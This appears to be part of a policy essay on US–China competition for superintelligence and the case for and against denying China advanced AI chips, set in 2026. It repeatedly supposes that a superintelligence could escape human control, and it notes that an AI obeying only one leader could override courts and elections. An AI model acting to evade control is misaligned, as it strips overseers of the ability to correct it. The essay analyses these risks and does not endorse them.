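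Even if people's willingness to abuse power varies much more within countries than between them, the country could still matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of the people likely to end up in charge in the United States would abuse absolute power, compared with 60 per cent in China. About 96 per cent of the variation would be within the countries and only 4 per cent between them, yet the risk of an abusive ruler would be a third lower if the United States won than if China did. The actual difference in risk depends on which kind of person each political system tends to put in charge, and nobody has measured that for rulers with a superintelligence.

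### Whether elections and courts would survive

An American president would have to defeat many more opponents than Xi Jinping would to control a superintelligence, which is the best reason to expect a difference between the two countries. Xi already leads the party, the state and the armed forces, so he would not need a coup to direct a Chinese superintelligence. In the United States, the states run elections, governors have their own police, and judges keep their jobs when they rule against the president. The president's party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026.

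A judge also placed a smaller check on the Pentagon on 23 November, ordering it to preserve the records of Project Meridian, an advisory panel on military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk (IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*). Congress may have more trouble getting information, because Trump has told federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks about their government work (Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*).

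These checks work best before anyone has a decisive strategic advantage. Lin ruled six months after Trump's order. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the armed forces during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judges would face a much stronger version of this argument if the government claimed that only a superintelligence was protecting the country from a Chinese attack.

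Courts also depend on other people to carry out their orders. If AI replaced those people and obeyed only the president, he could ignore court judgments and election results. American institutions could therefore survive a decisive advantage only if someone had built their authority into the system beforehand, for example by training it to obey court orders or by requiring several independent officials to approve its most important actions. A secret project racing against China would have less time to do this and fewer outsiders insisting on it.

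The value of an American win should therefore be an average over the people or groups who might control the superintelligence. Suppose democratic control is worth 1, and rule by one American or by the Chinese Communist Party is worth 0.5. If an American superintelligence had a 60 per cent chance of staying under democratic control and a 40 per cent chance of falling under one American's rule, an American win would be worth 0.8. In the earlier example, racing raised America's chance of being first from 70 to 90 per cent. Using the value of 0.8, the largest acceptable fall in the chance of keeping control of the AI would drop from about 11 to 8 per cent. Racing would look worse if it also made a seizure of power more likely.

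### How people in other countries see the two powers

Most of the world's people can't vote in the United States and have no more say over its president than over Xi. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about two dozen countries in spring 2025, around half of people in the typical country had a favourable view of the United States, compared with a little over a third for China. About a third trusted Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, and about a quarter trusted Xi. In ten rich countries that Pew surveys regularly, 35 per cent had a favourable view of the United States and 32 per cent had a favourable view of China.

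The United States has a modest advantage in the polls, but they predate its war with Iran and its dispute with Anthropic. They also measured opinions of today's governments, not of either one with a superintelligence. Distrust also exists inside American companies. Dennis reports that Sofia Liguori, an engineer in London, left Google DeepMind because of its growing work with the American and Israeli armed forces.

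One argument for foreigners to prefer an American win is that the United States naturalises nearly a million people each year, whereas China naturalises almost nobody. An AI that served the American national interest might therefore care about a wider group. But a million people is only about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and citizenship would help them only if citizens still had power. An alliance whose members could block the AI's use would protect foreigners more directly, though the United States would have to give up sole control of its most powerful technology.

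## Chip denial for those who want the United States first

People who want the United States to build superintelligence first usually also want to keep advanced chips out of China. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). A year later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told another Senate committee that America "must win the global AI competition" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). But Huang has spent years lobbying to sell more chips to China. He and Chhabra both want the United States to win, but they disagree about whether those sales would help.

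### What China can buy

The US government has never let Nvidia sell its best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin families, to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of an older chip, the H200. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the H200 as fully capable of training modern AI models. In January 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its presumption that it would refuse such sales and began to judge each application separately.

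Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on selling H200 chips to China. Sales may not reduce the supply for American customers or exceed half of what they buy. An outside laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, and the US government collects a 25 per cent tariff as they pass through the country.

Few H200s reached China at first. By May the Commerce Department had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly worried that chips passing through the United States might have hidden vulnerabilities.

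In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family chips, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. But around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without giving a reason.

The company made that announcement after Huang had resigned. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days after his resignation, at Trump's urging, and he still defends sales to China, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), so the halt may not last.

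Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. A rule the Commerce Department released on 16 November requires suppliers to get a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company more than a certain amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H200s, less than a tenth of what each of those internet companies bought. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report on the chips' use.

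The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and it had asked Congress to widen its authority through a Remote Access Security Act (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Congress has not passed that bill. A data centre company could argue that the department itself recently said it lacked the power to make this rule.

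Three other bills are in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* explains that the Chip Security Act would make businesses track their chips, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. All three were still pending on 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing.

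### From an American lead to chip denial

The usual argument for denial has four steps:

1. Developers need enormous computing power to train frontier models.
2. China cannot soon make enough good chips to replace foreign ones.
3. Denying China those chips therefore lengthens the American lead.
4. A longer American lead makes the outcome safer.

The first three steps are empirical claims about chips and AI development. The fourth is the US-first view, which facts about chips cannot establish.

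Chhabra supports the first step by comparing the two countries' resources. China has plenty of AI researchers, and in 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times as much as the United States did. He thinks China lags seriously only in chips. Anthropic says executives at leading Chinese developers name the shortage of computing power as a main obstacle.

A common objection is that a shortage of chips pushes Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. Anthropic replies that finding better training methods takes many experiments, which require chips. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips can also run more AI researchers. This is plausible, but it doesn't mean that chips decide everything. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation already makes up for about half of the delay caused by China's chip shortage.

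For the second step, Chhabra told senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies probably produced about a hundred times as many. Anthropic cites an analysis of Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans, which found that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

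Huawei is growing quickly, though. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who opposes the new bills, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The 2 per cent forecast could still be right, because Huawei's share would halve if its output of computing power nearly doubled again while Nvidia's nearly quadrupled. But that would be unusually fast growth for Nvidia, so the forecast needs some caution. Nvidia also supplies customers all over the world, whereas Beijing could reserve most of Huawei's chips for a single project.

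A lack of machinery limits Chinese chip production most. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and export controls prevent it from selling them to China. Anthropic says China also cannot make high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, in large quantities. If both claims are right, a ban on chipmaking equipment protects the second step better than a ban on chips does. Amodei wants both bans, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

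The third step is a matter of degree. By the institute's figures, if American chips would double Chinese developers' computing power, withholding the chips preserves about three months of the lead. Some developers could plausibly see that much of an increase, since the H200s in Hong Kong outnumbered the chips Huawei shipped in half a year. But three months is far less than the year or two that Anthropic wants, which would also require an end to distillation.

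Smuggling makes chip denial less effective. Huang told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it thought would divert them.

Some supporters of denial don't need the fourth step. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren said she wanted to rein in AI development and also to stop China's armed forces from using American AI technology. Someone could share her second aim without believing either country should hurry towards superintelligence.

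### The case for selling

Huang accepts that some chips should stay out of China. He wants American customers to get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than anyone else. But he also wants the world to build its AI on American technology, and he thinks a complete ban would push China to develop its own.

On one view, selling older chips to China today lengthens the American lead later. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, they will write their software for those chips and spend less on Huawei's. Huawei then earns less money to improve its products and has weaker ones to offer other countries. A ban gives Huawei a protected home market, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has valued at $50 billion.

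Tom's Hardware reports that some American officials also seem to have concluded that selling H200s while withholding newer chips could slow China's drive for self-sufficiency without giving up the American lead in performance. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, said in January that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chhabra disagrees with Kessler about the policy but starts from much the same facts, and his figures for the chip gap come partly from Kessler's testimony to Congress.

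The former congressman in Townhall cites satellite export controls as a precedent. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. He thinks the law damaged the American industry it was supposed to protect.

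Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, as Anthropic has in the opposite one. Huang's relationship with the Megaspeed executive has made lawmakers more suspicious of his advice, but it has no bearing on whether Chinese chipmakers would improve faster under a ban.

### Whether dependence is on offer

The H200 episode is a problem for Huang's argument because China can't come to depend on American chips unless it is willing to buy them. The US government offered China a better chip than Chinese companies could make in quantity, and the Chinese government kept most of the shipments out. Chhabra had warned senators that the Communist Party wants other countries to depend on China but will buy foreign technology only until it can replace it. He compares chip sales to the competition over 5G networks, in which he says foreign technology filled the gaps in China's supply chain until Chinese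 companies were strong enough to crowd out their rivals.

Anthropic also points out that China launched its main programmes for making its own chips years before the American controls began. China therefore already wanted its own industry, although the controls could still have made it try harder. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the concern that imports would slow self-sufficiency. He also said that access to American chips would make a "huge" difference, so he had good reason to play down any drawback.

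What holds Huawei back matters more than anyone's intentions. Huang's argument works if Huawei mainly lacks customers and money, because selling Nvidia chips in China would take both away. If it mainly lacks machines and memory, extra demand would do little to raise its output, and American sales would add to China's total chip supply. Anthropic's account of the bottlenecks supports the second possibility. Huawei's rapid growth supports the first to some extent, but it happened while Beijing was discouraging companies from buying American chips, so the American ban can't be the only cause.

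The satellite precedent has a similar weakness. Foreign companies could build a good satellite without American parts, but nobody outside the Netherlands can yet sell China an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. The comparison works better for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which now face American licensing rules and might turn to Chinese suppliers. A supporter of denial could therefore want strict rules for China and much lighter ones for other countries.

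Lost revenue is a weak objection to chip denial for now. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said demand for its newest chips was so far ahead of supply that the rule would not reduce total revenue (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). While demand stays that high, Nvidia can sell elsewhere what it doesn't sell to China, but the objection would become much stronger if demand fell.

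Chinese dependence on American chips might also let Washington threaten to cut off supplies in a crisis. But the chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working, and China's leaders can foresee this threat, which may be one reason they refused the H200s.

### How the date of superintelligence changes the answer

Much of the disagreement between Huang and Anthropic could come from how far ahead they are looking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that denial immediately adds three months to the American lead but also makes Chinese chipmakers improve faster, which shortens the lead by one month each year. After two years the lead would still be a month longer than if Nvidia had kept selling, but after five it would be two months shorter.

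With these numbers, denial is better if superintelligence is two years away, and sales are better if it is ten years away. Anthropic expects what it calls transformative AI by 2028, and Chhabra told senators that companies would build powerful AI before Trump leaves office. Huang's talk of markets and infrastructure makes more sense over a decade or longer. But if China would replace American chips just as fast whether or not the United States sold them, denial would be better no matter when superintelligence arrived.

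Retaliation could also shorten the American lead. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China had suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that the suspension was due to expire at the end of that month. American manufacturers need these metals for some electronics, and China could restrict rare earths too. A supporter of denial should subtract any resulting delay to American AI from the months that denial gains.

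### What should change a supporter's mind

Chhabra asks where the United States would be without the controls. Nobody can observe that, which makes it easy to count any outcome as a success. When Chinese models are close behind, Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. If they fell far behind, Anthropic could credit the controls. To avoid this, supporters could say in advance how much they expect the gap to grow.

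The November rule offers a chance to test whether denying chips lengthens the American lead. If Chinese developers lose most of their rented chips in 2027 and their models still trail American ones by only four to eight months, denial probably isn't lengthening the lead by much. A wider gap would be harder to interpret, because American developers have also been making their models more difficult to copy. It would help to know whether Chinese companies were delaying or shrinking their training runs for lack of chips.

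For supporters who want a lead for the sake of safety, the case for denial also depends on what American developers do with that lead. Since Nvidia can't meet demand, some of the chips that China doesn't get will go to American data centres, where developers can use them to build more capable models sooner. Denial could therefore both lengthen the lead and speed up the race. Amodei proposes combining denial with legal limits on how fast American companies may advance. Without those limits, the safety argument for denial becomes much weaker. Someone who mainly fears rule by the Chinese Communist Party could still favour denial, because a lead would make a Chinese victory less likely even if Americans used it only to advance faster.

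## Chip denial for those who think no country can win

People who think nobody would control a superintelligence see no benefit in merely stopping China from building it first. But denying China chips could still make losing control more or less likely, because it may change how fast developers work and whether the US and Chinese governments can agree on limits. People who hold this view have to judge the policy by those effects, and they disagree about them.

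Some people who once promoted the race now doubt that anyone could control what it produces. Alexandr Wang, who took out the 2025 advertisement about winning the "AI war", is now Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" alongside a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a ban on superintelligence. Agreeing with both of them does not settle what to do about chips.

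### The case against denial

Chip denial looks like part of a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a government racing to AGI has two priorities: to avoid slowing its own developers and to slow everyone else's. Denying China chips serves the second. An American official might favour it for another reason, such as keeping them from the Chinese armed forces, but Beijing can't see the official's motives. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, called the United States "the global leader" in the technology when it announced the November rule on rented chips.

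Rendall and colleagues think China might feel compelled to race to superintelligence if it came to believe a race was under way. They take no position on chip denial, but they see Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that it has not consistently been racing. By the same reasoning, China could take November's tightening as a sign the race had begun.

Denial may also reduce the trust the two countries need for an agreement. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to collaborate on safety. They consider this a serious loss because joint safety research might succeed even if every attempt to restrict AI failed. A joint limit on AI would require even more trust, since each government would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Chinese officials might suspect that American inspectors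 were looking for better ways to enforce the chip controls.

These arguments concern China's motives, but chip denial also affects its ability to build superintelligence. A government that badly wants superintelligence but lacks the chips may be less dangerous than one that has plenty of chips but feels little urgency. To show that denial makes the race worse, its opponents need to argue that the ambition it adds outweighs the computing power it takes away. Part of that ambition also predates the controls. The argument is more convincing when applied to the Chinese state, whose AI policy still focuses mostly on using AI in the economy. If American policy persuaded Xi Jinping that superintelligence mattered most, he could redirect far more money and electricity to it than any Chinese company has.

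### The case for denial

Zvi Mowshowitz worries about losing control of AI and also opposes selling advanced chips to China. In May 2025, he complained in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* that the American government was set on losing the AI race in the name of winning it. He argued that if winning was the priority, the government should at least try to win. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was "a bizarre pair of claims" and an example of a common mistake among people who work on AI safety.

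Mowshowitz criticised the government by the standard of its own aim, which is fair. But people who believe no country can win need a reason for chip denial that doesn't depend on winning.

People who think no country can win might still support chip denial because it slows a developer that might lose control. This matters if, as Rendall and colleagues warn, the least cautious developer decides for everybody. However, China's developers are behind. If an American company is going to build the first superintelligence anyway, slowing its Chinese competitors won't delay it, and could bring it forward by leaving more chips for American data centres.

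Someone who mainly wants more time should therefore prefer banning sales of chipmaking equipment to China over banning sales of chips. A chip ban mostly moves chips from the country that is behind to the one that is ahead, whereas an equipment ban can reduce the number of chips in the world, unless the equipment goes to chipmakers elsewhere that would not otherwise have had it.

Anthropic argues that close Chinese competition makes American companies rush their testing, and people can accept this argument without preferring an American win. If chip denial put Chinese developers further behind, American companies could be more careful. But President Trump already believed the lead was long. In September 2026 he said the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", CBS News reported. That is about twice the lead that most measurements suggest, yet he also said that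 the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". A longer lead might make companies more cautious, but it seems unlikely to change Trump's position.

One argument for denial is that it builds tools that an agreement to halt AI development would need. The worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose would rely on tracking AI chips to check that countries kept their promises. The November rule requires some of the same work. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Commerce Department expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers. If a data centre won't supply the information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule can also apply to chips already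 installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. The Chip Security Act would add tracking of the chips themselves.

These records would give inspectors a start, but they show who is renting the chips, and a joint limit would also require inspectors to know what the chips are computing. American export records also omit the chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China. Denial improves the records, but whenever it pushes a Chinese company from Nvidia to Huawei, they cover a smaller share of Chinese chips and the American government knows less about that company's computing power.

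### Limits on every country's chips

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere. Members would put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use. By comparison, the November rule applies to data centres that give a Chinese company more than about 750 H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The agreement would also ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for the heaviest duties under California's SB 53.

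This plan and chip denial both rely on chips being scarce, expensive and hard to make, but they treat the two countries very differently.

| | Chip denial aimed at China | The institute's proposed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whose chips it restricts | China's | Those of every member, including the United States |
| What American developers may do | Train models of any size | Train only small models |
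| What China may do | Use whatever chips it can make, buy or rent | Use chips in monitored facilities for permitted work |
| Who checks | American officials and exporters | International inspectors and each country's intelligence services |
| What success looks like | A longer American lead | Nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe |

For someone who believes any superintelligence would be uncontrollable, a data centre in Texas is as dangerous as one in Shenzhen. Chip denial does nothing about the one in Texas. But a coalition would probably still need something like chip denial for countries that refused to join, because a developer could otherwise move its chips to one of them.

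Rendall and colleagues raise two doubts about agreements of this kind. Governments might not accept the monitoring, and better algorithms will probably let developers eventually build superintelligence with ordinary hardware. The second doubt applies to chip denial too. Scher and colleagues propose to address it by banning research that makes dangerous AI easier to build, but research is much harder to inspect than a warehouse full of chips. They admit that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

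Other writers have proposed an international agency to regulate superintelligence, or a single international project modelled on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected that plan. Rendall and colleagues think the newer proposals face some of the same obstacles, and suggest starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety meetings.

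A former OpenAI researcher has argued online that even people who want to win the race need ways to verify a halt. If the United States built a safe superintelligence first, China could continue its own project and lose control of it, so the United States would have to be sure that China had stopped. He considers verification methods badly understudied, and points out that the two countries could also use them before either had built superintelligence.

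### How views and policies fit together

None of the main views supports a chip policy on its own. The table lists the extra premise each view needs to support each policy.

| View | To support denying China chips | To support selling China older chips | To support a limit on every country |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States should be first | Denial lengthens the lead more than it speeds up Chinese chipmaking | Dependence on American chips would hold Huawei back | The risk of losing control outweighs the value of the lead |
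| No country could keep control | Denial delays superintelligence or makes an agreement easier | Sales make China less likely to race or more likely to agree | Inspectors can catch cheating, and chips stay essential |
| Chinese control would be no worse than American control | Chinese developers are more likely to lose control | Chinese developers are at least as careful, or sales build trust | Losing control is a serious risk whichever country is first |
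| The United States should lead and also seek an agreement | China will still negotiate while the controls last | The United States can trade chips for concessions | China will accept a limit that leaves it behind, or the United States will give up its lead |

People who think Chinese control of superintelligence would be no worse than American control have no reason to prefer an American win for its own sake. Their position differs from the indifference view because they may be optimistic about keeping control of it. They could support chip denial for safety reasons alone if they also think American developers are more careful, but they should want China to have the chips if they think Chinese developers are.

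Plans that seek both a lead and an agreement depend heavily on timing. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed securing the lead and then using it to obtain a safety agreement. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume that China would not attack before the United States succeeded, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. He also assumed that the American government would want an agreement once it was winning. Amodei would combine chip denial with legal limits on American companies now, which avoids some of these problems, but China would still have to believe that the limits would last.

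### A case where only China slows down

Suppose denial raises the United States' chance of being first from 70 to 80 per cent, while American developers work as fast and as carefully as before. Suppose also that the risk of losing control is the same for both countries. As in the earlier example, American control is worth 1 and losing control is worth 0. All the numbers are invented.

| View | Risk of losing control | Value of Chinese control | Gain from denial |
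|---|---|---|---|
| The United States should be first | 20% | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Losing control is nearly certain | 98% | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Chinese control would be no worse | 20% | 1 | 0 |

The supporter of an American win gains the most from chip denial. Someone who expects to lose control in almost every case gains very little, even though she shares his opinion of Chinese rule. Anyone who judges denial only by the chance of keeping control gains nothing, because the risk of losing it is still 20 per cent.

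Denial might also delay the first superintelligence, but only in the 30 per cent of cases where China would have built it first. People who hope for a late rescue, such as a breakthrough in alignment, therefore gain much less from slowing China than from slowing whoever is ahead.

If Chinese developers are slightly more dangerous than American ones, with a 24 per cent risk of losing control compared with 20 per cent, chip denial raises the chance of keeping control by 0.4 percentage points. This small gain would disappear if denial also made the rivalry more bitter and added half a percentage point to each country's risk.

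The result is different for people who also want an agreement. Suppose an agreement would halve the risk of losing control and has a 60 per cent chance of being reached without chip denial. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent and values Chinese control at 0.5 should still support denial unless it cuts the chance of an agreement below about 12 per cent. Someone with the same values who puts the risk at 80 per cent should oppose denial if it cuts that chance below about 54 per cent. So two people who want the same things can disagree about chip denial because one thinks losing control is more likely. Much also depends on how far denial harms negotiations.

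### Controls and talks in autumn 2026

The American and Chinese governments negotiated about AI in autumn 2026 while the United States was tightening its chip controls. On 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said he expected no moves towards guardrails and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). On the same day, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI. The White House then announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), but neither limits what anyone can build.

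The timing in November was more awkward, because the rule on rented chips took effect on the 19th (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, but the meeting went ahead. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account mentioned chips. Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

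The next day Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump also said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none.

American officials evidently saw no contradiction. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also announced the understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said in the same interview that the United States had curtailed China's remote access to chips, and that the military understanding had "nothing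 to do with competition".

These events are good evidence against the claim that chip controls make talks impossible. Beijing objected strongly to the rule but did not cancel the meeting or refuse to discuss AI. They are weaker evidence that full denial and cooperation can coexist, because Washington was still offering H200s. In a television interview that week, Trump suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years. The talks may also have softened the controls. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says Trump had put off tougher limits, and quotes him saying "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there".

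Further restrictions may end China's restraint. Analysts told CNA that Beijing was ready to retaliate with similar measures, and China's tariff truce with the United States runs only until 10 January 2027.

The "joint guardrails" may amount to little. KJZZ found no details of what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. VOA reports that no written statement after the meeting mentioned the military understanding, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how it would work. The understanding would only require a person to take part in launching a major operation, so either country could keep to it perfectly and still train a superintelligence. In Shenzhen, Trump also said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

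Talking requires little of the two governments, but a joint limit would require them to stop profitable work and admit each other's inspectors. The talks don't show that China would accept such a limit while the United States was denying it chips, or that it would do so if the United States stopped. They also don't show that the controls led China to talk, since the September dialogue came before the November rule. Nobody knows whether the two leaders would have agreed on more without that rule.

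The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they signed a written agreement that restricted both countries' developers and allowed inspections while the chip controls were still in force, that would be much stronger evidence that denying China chips is compatible with a joint limit. If China instead offered inspections in exchange for chips, people who fear losing control of AI would have a strong reason to accept, while supporters of an American lead would have to decide how much of that lead to give up.
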